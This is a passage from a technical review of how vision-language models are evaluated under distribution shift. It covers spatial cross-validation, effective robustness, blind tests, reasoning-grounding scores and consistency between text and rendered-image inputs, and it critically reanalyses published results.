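Ecologists had studied this problem for years before it reached satellite models. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, simulated the abundance of a species on 100 artificial landscapes of 50 by 50 cells. They trained a model on each landscape and compared several ways of estimating its error. Because the landscapes were artificial, they could also find the true error, by applying each model to the other 99. Random splits gave errors that were too low. Two alternatives came much closer:

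- **Blocks:** whole squares of neighbouring cells go into either the training or the test set. The blocks had to be substantially larger than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated, about 10 cells.
- **Buffers:** each test cell has a ring around it from which no training data may come. A ring as wide as the correlation distance was enough.

Blocks without buffers still leak at their edges because tiles on either side of a border remain neighbours, as *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) points out. The buffer also has to suit the model's input size. If each input is 200 metres wide, two inputs with centres 150 metres apart overlap by 50 metres. In a study of alpine habitats, *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models Against a Supervised Baseline* (2025) divided the land into blocks of about 1.5 kilometres and kept training and validation data at least 128 metres from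 the patches used to test change over time. Leaving out those patches and their buffer removed about 9% of the labelled training and validation area.

*Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) summarises an objection to blocking from Wadoux and colleagues, who found that it greatly underestimates a map's accuracy over a region that has already been sampled. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge a related danger. If one block holds all the mountains, leaving it out forces a model trained on lowlands to predict for mountains, which it may never have to do in use.

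The disagreement is mostly about the intended use. A random split is a realistic test if the model will fill in the land between labelled points all over a valley, because there will always be training data nearby. Blocks or whole held-out regions are more realistic if the model will be used in another country. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports results for both random and block splits and treats them as bounds on the true performance. That is reasonable for the Kathmandu Valley, but accuracy in another country could fall below both because all the blocks are in the same valley.

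### Robustness beyond accuracy

A model that is more accurate on the standard test is usually more accurate on shifted tests too, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method has improved robustness or just accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but its accuracy has fallen nearly three times as much.

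Their measure, effective robustness, compares a model with what others of the same standard accuracy achieve:

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

Here β(a₁) is the expected accuracy after the shift for a model that scores a₁ on the standard test. Taori and colleagues fit β to the results of 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fit is a straight line once both accuracies are converted to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). If ordinary models with 80% on the standard test typically score 68% after the shift, and those with 90% typically score 80%, the two models above have effective robustness of +7 and −4 points.

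A model with high effective robustness isn't necessarily useful. Models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. But those built on ResNet-50, a standard network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a₂ that a method causes, and require both measures to be positive.

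Effective robustness became harder to interpret with CLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions from the web, which seemed exceptionally robust. The amount of training data doesn't explain this. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that discarding training images at random lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. The content of the data does matter, and this raises the question of which test should count as "familiar".

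Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of familiar test can reverse which models look more robust. Models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned web photographs, looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet when ImageNet was the familiar test, but less robust when the familiar test was drawn from YFCC. Each group was less accurate on the test drawn from the other's training data, which lowered the score expected of it on the new data.

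Their refinement predicts a₂ from accuracy on both familiar tests. With this change, the average advantage of models trained on LAION, another set of web images, fell from 5.96 points to zero. Some gains remained in models that Shi and colleagues downloaded instead of training themselves. On ImageNet-R, one of the shifted tests, the advantage of OpenCLIP models trained on LAION fell from 39.8 points to 7.5. But the calculation requires knowing what data every model was trained on, and the makers of most commercial VLMs don't disclose that.

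### Contamination and small numbers of regions

When training data are undisclosed, it is also uncertain whether a test is out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model. A model trained on much of the web may have seen the test images, or many like them. Shi and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) gives reason for concern, reporting that training CLIP on different subsets of data changed its effective robustness on sketches and other stylised images, but barely changed it on a test of realistic ones.

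Contamination can distort a comparison of regions too. If a model was trained on the test photographs from France but not those from Ghana, part of the gap in scores comes from memorization. Using photographs taken after the model's training ended would avoid this but would add a shift in time.

Small samples can create gaps between regions by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of five regions, and the test has 100 questions per region. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points. On average, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 65%, and the highest about 11 points more. With fewer questions, the gap grows. *Chaos Is a LADDER* calls the worst-location score extremely brittle on a set of wildlife photographs, where some locations have only a handful of images. Taori and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are based on the binomial distribution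 and remain valid for small samples. For seven right answers out of ten, the 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%.

Adding more questions per region doesn't help much in predicting accuracy in an untested region. If a model scores 80%, 74%, 70%, 66% and 60% in five regions, with 1,000 questions in each, treating all 5,000 questions as one sample gives a mean of 70%, plus or minus 1.3 points. That margin applies only to the average over these five regions. If they represent a larger population of regions, the sample size is five, and the 95% interval for the population's mean is 70% plus or minus 9.5 points. Accuracy in a single new region could easily fall outside that interval. The calculation also assumes that the regions were drawn at random, which is rarely true, since benchmarks tend to cover the places where images and annotators were available.

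The number in brackets after a *WILDS* score, such as 32.3 (1.3) for FMoW-WILDS, is the standard deviation of the score across separately trained copies of the model. It does not include the uncertainty from having only five regions.

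## Does reasoning tied to the image hold up better under a shift?

The hypothesis is that a model whose reasoning steps follow the visible evidence loses less accuracy when learned shortcuts stop working. Suppose damaged houses in an agent's training images nearly always had a blue sheet over the roof. The agent could learn to label houses by the sheet alone, and it would score well until it reached a town where blue sheets are an ordinary roof covering. An agent whose reasoning trace mentions a fallen wall or a sagging roof should lose less accuracy there, since those signs still mean damage.

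Even if tying reasoning to the image helps, it won't help with every shift. A driving model in Tokyo may correctly report "a red triangle pointing down" and still fail to stop, because it applies the wrong rule to Japanese stop signs.

### Scoring each step against the video

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the hypothesis with a score they call the Step Grounding Rate (SGR). They prompt a model to write out its reasoning about a video, and a grammatical parser picks out each step's claims about objects, actions, times and positions. Their program then finds the matching frames and runs an object detector, a tracker and an action recogniser to see whether the frames support each claim. For a trace of N steps,

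g(r_i) = verified claims in step i ÷ all claims in step i

SGR = (1/N) · Σ g(r_i)

A step that mentions a chair, a table and a laptop scores 0.67 if the detectors find only the chair and the table. If the other two steps in the trace score 1 and 0, the SGR is (0.67 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.56. Steps that the detectors can't check, about 14% of the total, are left out of the average.

Two annotators checked 120 steps and agreed with the automatic labels 86% of the time. A bigger limitation is that the detector recognizes only 80 kinds of object, and neither "house" nor "bridge" is among them, so scoring the flood agent would require different detectors. A shift to radar images would also affect the detectors, not just the model.

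Three related scores use the same method. The Hallucination Rate is the share of steps with at least one unsupported claim, so the step with the missing laptop counts in full. The Visual Reliance Score divides the fall in SGR after edits to relevant parts of the video by the fall after edits to irrelevant parts. The Temporal Consistency Score multiplies the similarity between the model's successive descriptions of the scene by 1 if the video justifies keeping or changing the description, and by 0 if it doesn't. Oddly, a model that rightly changes its description gets a lower score than one that rightly keeps it, because the new description is less similar to the old one.

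### A correlation from eight models

Rahman and colleagues tested eight models on three benchmarks: STAR (questions about short video clips), R2R (following directions through buildings) and TEACh (household tasks with spoken-style instructions). The shifted versions contain new kinds of objects and actions, new houses and new recipes. None of them changes the sensor or compares countries.

Across the resulting 24 pairs of scores, they report a correlation of 0.83 between SGR on the familiar data and retention on the shifted data. They call this a "behavioral law" and argue that it is independent of a model's size and general ability. The STAR results, in per cent, with retention calculated from the two accuracies, are:

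| Model | Accuracy | SGR | Accuracy after shift | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.3 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4V | 74.6 | 68.3 | 67.7 | 90.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 73.2 | 65.4 | 64.9 | 88.7 |
| InternVL2-7B | 72.1 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 87.7 |
| Video-LLaVA | 71.4 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 88.0 |
| VideoLLaMA | 68.9 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 84.8 |
| VideoChat | 67.8 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 82.4 |
| CLIP-ViL | 62.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 78.2 |

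Accuracy and SGR rank the eight models in the same order, on R2R and TEACh as well. Within each benchmark, both measures correlate with retention at 0.98 to 0.99. Ordinary accuracy alone could therefore have predicted these models' retention just as well as SGR, which requires running a detector.

Those correlations are also higher than the published ones, which are 0.81 for STAR, 0.85 for R2R and 0.82 for TEACh. Pooling all 24 points from the published tables gives 0.95 instead of 0.83. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The higher correlations make the link look stronger, but they also mean that SGR can explain less beyond what accuracy already does.

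Pooling the benchmarks also understates how well accuracy predicts retention. Over all 24 data points, the correlation is only 0.59, which makes SGR look like a far better predictor. The correlation is low mainly because TEACh is harder than STAR. The models are on average 19 points less accurate on TEACh, but their retention is almost the same on both.

Rahman and colleagues report that SGR still predicts retention after adjustment for accuracy, with a partial correlation of 0.68. The same calculation on the STAR table alone gives about 0.6, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. Eight models are too few to separate SGR from accuracy when the two are so closely correlated. Counting each model three times, once per benchmark, doesn't give 24 independent tests.

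They also say that whenever two models are within one point in accuracy, the one with the higher SGR loses less. Their tables contradict this. InternVL2-7B and Video-LLaVA are less than a point apart in accuracy on all three benchmarks, and InternVL2-7B has the higher SGR on each, but it also loses more on each (8.9 points against 8.6 on STAR).

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. One, CLIP-ViL, was never trained to follow instructions and writes very little reasoning when asked, which partly explains its low SGR. As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the result.

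### What the controls rule out

As one control, Rahman and colleagues compare only the five models with about 7 billion parameters. SGR varies among these models by 10.8 points on STAR, and they report that it correlates with retention at 0.78. Size therefore doesn't explain the correlation, but ability still could. Accuracy also varies, by 5.4 points, and LLaVA-1.6 scores highest on both SGR and accuracy, while VideoChat scores lowest.

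In another control, Rahman and colleagues tested the SGR score itself by altering the traces: they swapped left and right, exchanged objects and reversed the order of events. SGR fell by 26 to 41 points; for GPT-4V it fell from 68.3% to 29.4%. Randomly assembled claims scored 18.3%. The score evidently depends on whether a statement fits the video, not just on how fluently it is written.

A random list of objects is an easy baseline to beat, though. Given that a clip comes from a kitchen, a model can predict that it contains a table and a cup without using the video. A more informative baseline would be the score of a trace that the same model writes without the video.

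The last control changes either the video or the wording of the question. Accuracy fell by about 8 points in both cases, but SGR fell by 18.2 points when the video changed and only 3.1 when the wording did. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that the models depend on the visual input, but it could equally mean that they don't. If the cup moves from the left of the table to the right, a model that follows the video will write "right", and the detectors will confirm it. SGR falls when the model keeps writing "left". The same ambiguity affects the Visual Reliance Score, which is highest for GPT-4o partly because hiding relevant objects lowered its SGR by 28.4 points, the largest drop of any model.

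### Taking the image away

A blind test is a more direct check, because if a model answers equally well without the image, its score can't come from the image. The usual measure is visual gain, the score with the image minus the score without it.

Even strong models can score surprisingly well on visual benchmarks without seeing the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without them.

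Some of the retained accuracy comes from lucky guesses. MicroVQA offers up to five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5.1 keeps 71% of its accuracy but only 57% of its lead over guessing, which falls from roughly 42 points to 24. Another of the six benchmarks uses yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%, which is most of what a mediocre model scores.

The wording of a blind test also affects the results. Asadi and colleagues normally left the image out without saying so. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suspect the model picks up on hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as if an image were there, but they didn't examine its internal workings. Whatever the reason, a blind test that asks for a guess may understate how much of a benchmark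 a model can answer from text.

Training can strengthen such shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers, which are unlikely to carry over to a hospital that asks its questions differently.

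### The blind test in OmniEarth

Models specialised in satellite imagery may also have learned to answer from the text. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested general and specialised models without the images on *OmniEarth*, a benchmark of 28 satellite-image tasks. They report that most specialised models do nearly as well without the images as with them, while some general models do clearly worse. They suggest that repeated training on similar question templates taught the specialised models to rely on the text.

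In the detailed results, this depends heavily on the task. The scores below are for writing captions and for drawing a box around a named object, and the blind scores are calculated from the published gains. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with reference captions, and is multiplied by 1,000 here. The box score is the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5.

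| Model | Captions, with image | Captions, blind | Boxes, with image | Boxes, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general) | 151.9 | 51.5 | 16.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 137.8 | 76.7 | 64.8 | 1.5 |
| GeoChat (specialised) | 138.1 | 121.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| SkySenseGPT (specialised) | 125.6 | 123.4 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| VHM-7B (specialised) | 113.0 | 112.1 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| EarthDial-RGB (specialised) | 72.7 | 64.8 | 54.7 | 0.4 |

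VHM-7B keeps 99% of its caption score without the image, so its captions must be largely generic. But it gets 41.6% of boxes right with the image and none without it. It would therefore be too broad to say that the model relies on text, because it can clearly use an image when the task requires one.

A large gain isn't always a sign of better vision, either. If GPT-4o correctly says that it can't see an image when none is provided, its reply will share few words with the reference caption and its blind score will drop. A blind test can't distinguish that drop from one caused by close attention to the picture. Not all general models lose a lot without the image. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, keeps 83% of its caption score.

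A model can also gain little from the images because it fails the task with or without them. In a task on telling the four seasons apart, GeoChat, VHM-7B and EarthDial-RGB score 26 to 27% with the images, about what guessing would give, so removing the images can hardly lower their scores.

### Whether the trace reflects what the model used

SGR measures whether the statements in a trace are true of the image, but a model can write true statements and base its answer on something else. A blind test shows whether the image matters, but not which part of it. Reading the trace doesn't help much in working out what the model relied on. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they hadn't supplied, the models described them in confident detail more than 60% of the time.

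*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gets closer by removing a single object. An image editor erases, say, a backpack from a photograph, and the model answers the same question about both versions. The shift in its answer is half the sum of the changes in probability over all the options:

shift = ½ · Σ |p_before(k) − p_after(k)|

If "yes" falls from 80% to 50% and "no" rises from 20% to 50%, the shift is 0.3. If the model's traces are faithful, they should mention the backpack more often when removing it causes a large shift. The test measures this as the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the model mentions the object.

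Across eight open VLMs, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-38B, the average correlation for reasoning written before the answer was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. For explanations written after the answer, it was 0.30 and 0.26. All four correlations are weak. The models often left out an object that had changed their answer and mentioned one that hadn't.

Noise accounts for some of the weakness. As a check, the editor reprocessed 500 images without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, reprocessing alone shifted its answers by 0.079 on average, against 0.138 when an object was removed. So over half of the shift could have come from small changes in the pixels or in the reasoning, which would lower the correlation even for a fairly faithful model. When it answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096, so noise may also explain part of the difference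 between the two orders. The test switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes where possible, so its results may not apply to those modes.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) altered the reasoning traces of models trained to include pieces of the image in their reasoning. Changing the image pieces barely affected the answers, while changing the text affected them a lot. This could mean that the models don't use visual evidence, or that they can still get it from the original image.

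The most useful test of the hypothesis would improve a model's grounding and then check whether its performance drops less under a shift. Some work has improved grounding. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, had models detect and rewrite reasoning steps that didn't match the image. The share of unfaithful steps fell, but final-answer accuracy stayed about the same. The box training described earlier also improved grounding far more than accuracy. Neither experiment tested the models on a new sensor or a new country.

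It remains plausible that reasoning tied to the image holds up better under a shift, and the results for the eight models in Rahman and colleagues' study are consistent with this. They are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that better models both describe videos more accurately and cope better with new ones. Until someone compares models that are equally accurate but differ in grounding, a high SGR is weak evidence that a model can be trusted on radar images or in an unfamiliar region.

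## Does a model answer the same when content comes as text or as an image?

Rendered text is the cleanest test of a change in modality because a legible image of a typed problem keeps all its information, while a change of sensor usually loses some. The test is narrow, though, since training data contains many screenshots and scanned pages but few radar images.

### REST: one question in three forms

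Van Sprang and colleagues built REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests) on this idea. The image form shows the question as black text on a white background. The mixed form splits the question, for example by showing the facts of a maths problem as an image and giving the final question as text below it.

Most of the questions come from three existing collections: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (maths word problems). Models may have trained on these in text form, which would favour text. The team therefore also generated 150 new puzzles, called SOEBench, along these lines:

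A + B = 7, 2A + C = 8, B + C = 9. What is 3B − A + C?

(The answer is 17.) The puzzles use only digits, the letters A to E and simple operators, so they are hard to misread.

REST's main score extends agreement to three forms, and a second score looks only at questions the model can solve in some form:

agreement = questions with the same answer in all three forms ÷ all questions

failure rate = questions right in only one or two forms ÷ questions right in at least one

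The table gives results for seven of the 15 models as percentages. Agreement is an average over all four question sets, and the last two columns show accuracy on GSM-Symbolic.

| Model | Agreement | Maths, typed | Maths, as image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
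| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 79.4 | 50.5 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 15.5 | 0.7 |

These are small or mid-sized models from 2025 or earlier, and the commercial ones ran with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Size alone doesn't fix the problem. InternVL3 scored 78.4% with 14 billion parameters and only 80.8% with 78 billion, and the 72-billion version of Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly lower than the 32-billion one.

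A model can be about as accurate on images as on text and still answer many questions differently. On MMLU, GPT-5-mini got 89.3% right from text and 87.8% from images. It answered 93.4% of the questions correctly in at least one form, but got 13.3% of those wrong in another form (its failure rate), or about 12% of all questions. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary instability, which REST doesn't measure because it never repeats the typed question.

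A model's answers can also match across forms and still be wrong. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny gave matching answers in all three forms for 20.3% of the GSM-Symbolic problems, but nearly all of those answers were wrong.

### Reading errors and reasoning errors

A model may fail on a rendered question because it misreads a word. To control for this, Van Sprang and colleagues ask each model in a separate request to transcribe the picture (optical character recognition, or OCR). They then score only the questions for which the model transcribed every letter and digit correctly. This filter raises no model's agreement by more than two points, so misread text accounts for little of the inconsistency.

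The control doesn't fully rule out reading errors, because a model that copies a question perfectly when asked to may still read it less carefully when solving it. Telling models to transcribe the question and then solve it in the same response gave mixed results. On the equation puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-32B improved from 75.2% to 85.2%, while InternVL3-2B fell from 33.3% to 9.3%.

Van Sprang and colleagues also used the puzzles to test whether models favour text even on material they can't have memorised. They conclude that models "inherently perform better through the text modality", but six of the 15 models did better on the puzzles as images than as text. Some of the six were ahead by only one puzzle, but InternVL3-2B scored 33.3% from images and 14.0% from text.

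A different explanation is that models reason less when the question is an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on questions given as text and as images. Responses to images were 5 to 19 times shorter and often left out the calculation. On GSM8K, the collection of maths problems behind GSM-Symbolic, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% from text and 30.7% from images. When it first transcribed the image and then received the transcript as a new text question, it scored 94.8%. The model could evidently read and solve the problems, but often didn't do both when given only the image.

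REST prompts models to reason step by step in every form, which may be why most of its better models show much smaller gaps in maths. Their answers still differ between forms in some cases. Shorter reasoning therefore seems to explain many of the large failures but perhaps not these remaining differences, unless the models still reason less about images when told to work step by step.

Details of the prompt can matter as much as whether the content comes as text or as an image. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on GSM8K when the image contained both the problem and the instruction, but 4.5% when the instruction was typed and only the problem was in the image. Difficulty reading the image can't plausibly explain the gap, since the model scored higher when the image contained more text.

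GPT-5.2 (December 2025) also shows that the size of the loss from text to image depends on the set-up. It lost only 1.4 points on MMLU in Sun and colleagues' test, but *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a 13-point loss on 500 text-only knowledge questions, apparently also from MMLU. The other 1,000 questions in VISTA-Bench also come with an ordinary image. Across all 1,500, GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% with typed questions to 57.8% with rendered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%. A strong model can therefore handle typed and rendered questions almost equally well, but a single benchmark isn't enough to establish that it does.

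### Resolution, tokens, font and colour

REST+ varies the appearance of the picture by rendering each of 1,085 MMLU questions in three fonts at three resolutions, measured in dots per inch (DPI), plus once in colour. InternVL3-14B had the highest agreement, at 72.1%, and GPT-5-mini reached 67.6%. These figures are lower than REST's partly because there are more versions to match. A model with an independent 96% chance of keeping its answer on each picture would keep it on all ten only 66% of the time.

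**Resolution** mostly affects how well a model reads the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of questions perfectly at 200 DPI but only 57.4% at 50 DPI, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 73.4%. On the questions it transcribed perfectly, accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 82.1%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on such questions fell somewhat more, from 87.5% to 84.0%. However, the questions a model can read at 50 DPI may be shorter or easier than the rest, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

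Visual tokens usually increase with resolution, so REST+ can't fully separate the two. InternVL3-14B uses about 1,600 visual tokens for a picture at any resolution, compared with 168 tokens for the typed question. A large number of tokens doesn't ensure consistency, since Phi-4's agreement on correctly read questions fell from 21.7% to 14.1% as its visual tokens rose from 425 at 50 DPI to 1,631 at 200 DPI. Only Qwen2.5-VL-32B needed fewer tokens for pictures than for text. At 50 DPI it used about 104 visual tokens, compared with 142 for the typed question, and was 1.8 points more accurate.

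**Font** made little difference in Van Sprang and colleagues' REST+, where accuracy usually varied by less than two points. Sun and colleagues found swings of up to 47 points. They attribute the difference between the studies to measuring accuracy instead of consistency, but that can't be the whole explanation because Van Sprang and colleagues also report accuracy by font. The choice of fonts is a more likely reason. Van Sprang's team checked that its cursive font was legible even at the lowest resolution, while the largest losses in Sun's study came from a font that imitates handwriting. In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues, a brush-script font lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 68.5% to 64.5%.

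Thirteen of the 15 models were more accurate on red text than on black, but the red questions may have been easier. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, scored 86.8% on red and 81.9% on black at the same resolution. Each question appeared in only one colour besides black, assigned in rotation, so every model's red score covers the same 181 or so questions, while its black score covers all 1,085. A score near 85% on 181 questions also has a sampling error of about five points either way. Comparing each red question with its own black version would remove any difference in difficulty.

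### Adding sound, and asking which form a model prefers

Some newer systems, called omni models, accept audio as well as text and images. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 10,220 multiple-choice items covering recognition, space, time, language and general knowledge. Each item has a context in one modality and four options in another. For example, the context might be a picture of a barking dog and the options four sound clips, or the context might be the bark and the options four written labels. Each item appears in all six arrangements of text, image and audio, which makes 61,320 questions.

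Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy of the models tested, at 70.6%, compared with 91.5% for people. Its accuracy ranged from 88.6% when it matched an image to written options to 58.9% when it matched a sound to images. In one example, it identified a didgeridoo from its sound when the options were words but picked the wrong instrument when they were pictures.

XModBench measures consistency by the standard deviation of accuracy across the six arrangements, so a lower number means more consistent accuracy. It was 11.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for people. The open model PandaGPT scored 0.5, but only because it was guessing, with an accuracy of about 25% in every arrangement. Comparing overall accuracies also doesn't show whether answers to individual items change.

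To find out which modality a model handles best, Wang and colleagues replace one modality with another and hold the rest of the question fixed. Their comparison of text with images is

Δ = (Acc[A→V] − Acc[A→T]) + (Acc[V→A] − Acc[T→A])

where A, V and T stand for audio, vision and text, and the arrow runs from context to options. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this gives (58.9 − 71.0) + (60.8 − 64.4), or about −16 points. Because the formula adds two differences, the average cost of replacing text with an image is half that, about 8 points. Replacing text with audio costs about 24 points on average, and replacing an image with audio about 17.

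Text has an advantage here that it doesn't have in REST, because the words "dog barking" name the answer, whereas a picture or a recording has to be recognised first. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher when choosing a label for an image than when choosing an image for a label, but the second task requires it to interpret four images instead of one. People also scored 3.8 points lower on the second task.

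A model may be more accurate with text and still follow an image when the two conflict. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models adopted the contradicting claim more readily when the passage was an image than when it was typed. When a typed passage and one shown as an image disagreed, which one a model followed depended on the model, the dataset and the order of the inputs. An agent that reads a typed road list and a conflicting photographed map could therefore reach a different answer depending on which it opened first.

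### Does a gap between text and image representations cause the disagreement?

Researchers have found that text and image vectors tend to occupy different regions of their shared space inside the language model, a separation called the modality gap. Van Sprang and colleagues propose this gap as the reason a model answers differently when the same question comes as text or as an image. If the two versions produce distant vectors, later computation may treat them differently.

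Their evidence comes from the open models in REST and 1,000 images from ImageNet, each with a written label. They average the vectors of all the tokens in an image, do the same for each label, and compare the two averages by cosine similarity:

sim(I, T) = (ī · t̄) / (‖ī‖ ‖t̄‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The alignment score is the share of images whose most similar label is the correct one, measured at the layer where that share is highest. Models with higher alignment also had higher agreement on REST, and this held when pictures of the written labels replaced the photographs.

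This is a correlation across about a dozen models at most, and better training could improve both quantities without one causing the other. Van Sprang and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work. The score also measures only matching, so a model could score well even if all its image vectors lay far from all its text vectors, as long as a photograph of a cat was closer to "cat" than to any other label.

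Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, looked for the parts of the representation that carry the answer. They used spatial and general-knowledge items from XModBench, but compared audio with images, not text with images. The three models were Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5, which gave different answers to the two forms on 23 to 70% of the items, depending on the model and task. The method has three steps:

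1. Record the model's internal state h, a long vector, at the point where it is about to write A, B, C or D. Train a simple classifier to predict the model's own choice from h. The classifier uses only three directions in the space, which Cho and Park call the Answer Subspace.
2. Remove those three directions from the states for the audio and image versions. Train a second classifier on what remains to predict whether the two answers will differ, and condense the directions it relies on to two.
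3. Push the state along either set of directions during a run and see whether the answer changes.

The push is

h′ = h + αBδ

where B contains the directions of the subspace, δ says which way to move within it, and α how far, in standard deviations of the states along those directions.

The second classifier was right 66 to 73% of the time (chance is 50%), so the remainder holds some information about which items will split. But pushing the state along its two directions changed at most 5% of answers, no more than random directions did. The largest push in the Answer Subspace changed 83 to 100% of answers. Cho and Park then took items on which both forms had produced the same answer. Applying the largest push to only one form made the answers differ on 77 to 100% of these items, while pushing both forms the same way made them differ on 5 to 25%.

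Moving the answer representation changes the answer, which establishes cause in a limited sense. This is close to what one would expect, because step 1 selects the directions that distinguish one answer from another. The result doesn't show why a recording and an image of the same event lead to different answers.

The size of the push is another reason for caution. The clear result came from a push of 40 standard deviations. In pairs that disagreed naturally, the two states were a median of only 2 to 3 standard deviations apart, though that distance may have been measured at a later layer. With pushes of 5 standard deviations or less, pushing one form created no more disagreement than pushing both.

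One of the controls counts against the simplest version of the proposed mechanism, in which images and audio differ by a constant offset that determines which items split. If that were true, subtracting the offset should make the splits harder to predict. Cho and Park subtracted the average difference between the modalities, and the second classifier's accuracy barely changed. Whatever distinguishes the items that split seems to be specific to each item, and it could simply be difficulty. Whether the same holds for text and images is untested.

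Neither study shows that the distance between text and image representations causes inconsistent answers. A direct test would train a model to bring the two closer together and check whether agreement rises. Sun and colleagues ran the closest experiment. They fine-tuned the language-model part of two open models, pairing images of questions with the reasoning each model had written for the typed versions. Accuracy on images rose to match or exceed accuracy on text, so teaching a model to reason from images can close the accuracy gap. But the training may also have moved the representations, so the distance between them could still explain the inconsistency.

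### From rendered text to natural scenes

A caption, unlike a question rendered as an image, can omit information needed for the answer. Comparing a photograph with its caption is therefore fair only if both contain that information, and the easiest way to check is to test whether people can answer from either one. In XModBench, people scored 86 to 96% in all six arrangements, so most of the needed information was present.

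Natural images also require the model to recognise objects, work out where they are and connect them with what it knows, which a page of text doesn't. According to *Revealing the Impact of Visual Text Style on Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026), models tested on the POPVQA benchmark recall fewer facts about something they see in an image than about the same thing mentioned by name, even when they recognise it. An agent could identify a bridge in a photograph but fail to recall the weight limit it would have given if told the bridge's name.

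Chess allows a closer comparison, since a list of pieces and squares describes a position completely. Van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about positions shown as a photograph of a real board, as a flat diagram and as text. One question was whether the white bishop could capture a black pawn in one move. GPT-5-mini, the model with the highest agreement on REST, answered 96.4% correctly from text, 94.0% from the diagram and 61.5% from the photograph. Guessing would give about 50%.

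Most of the drop in accuracy came between the diagram and the photograph, which suggests that identifying real pieces from an angle was harder than reasoning about the position. Van Sprang and colleagues say that inconsistency persists even when a model can report the state of the board. They give GPT-5-mini's agreement across the three forms as 77.5%, but that figure must come from a different selection of questions than the accuracies. With those accuracies, all three answers could be right on at most 61.5% of questions and all wrong on at most 3.6%, so agreement could not exceed about 65%.

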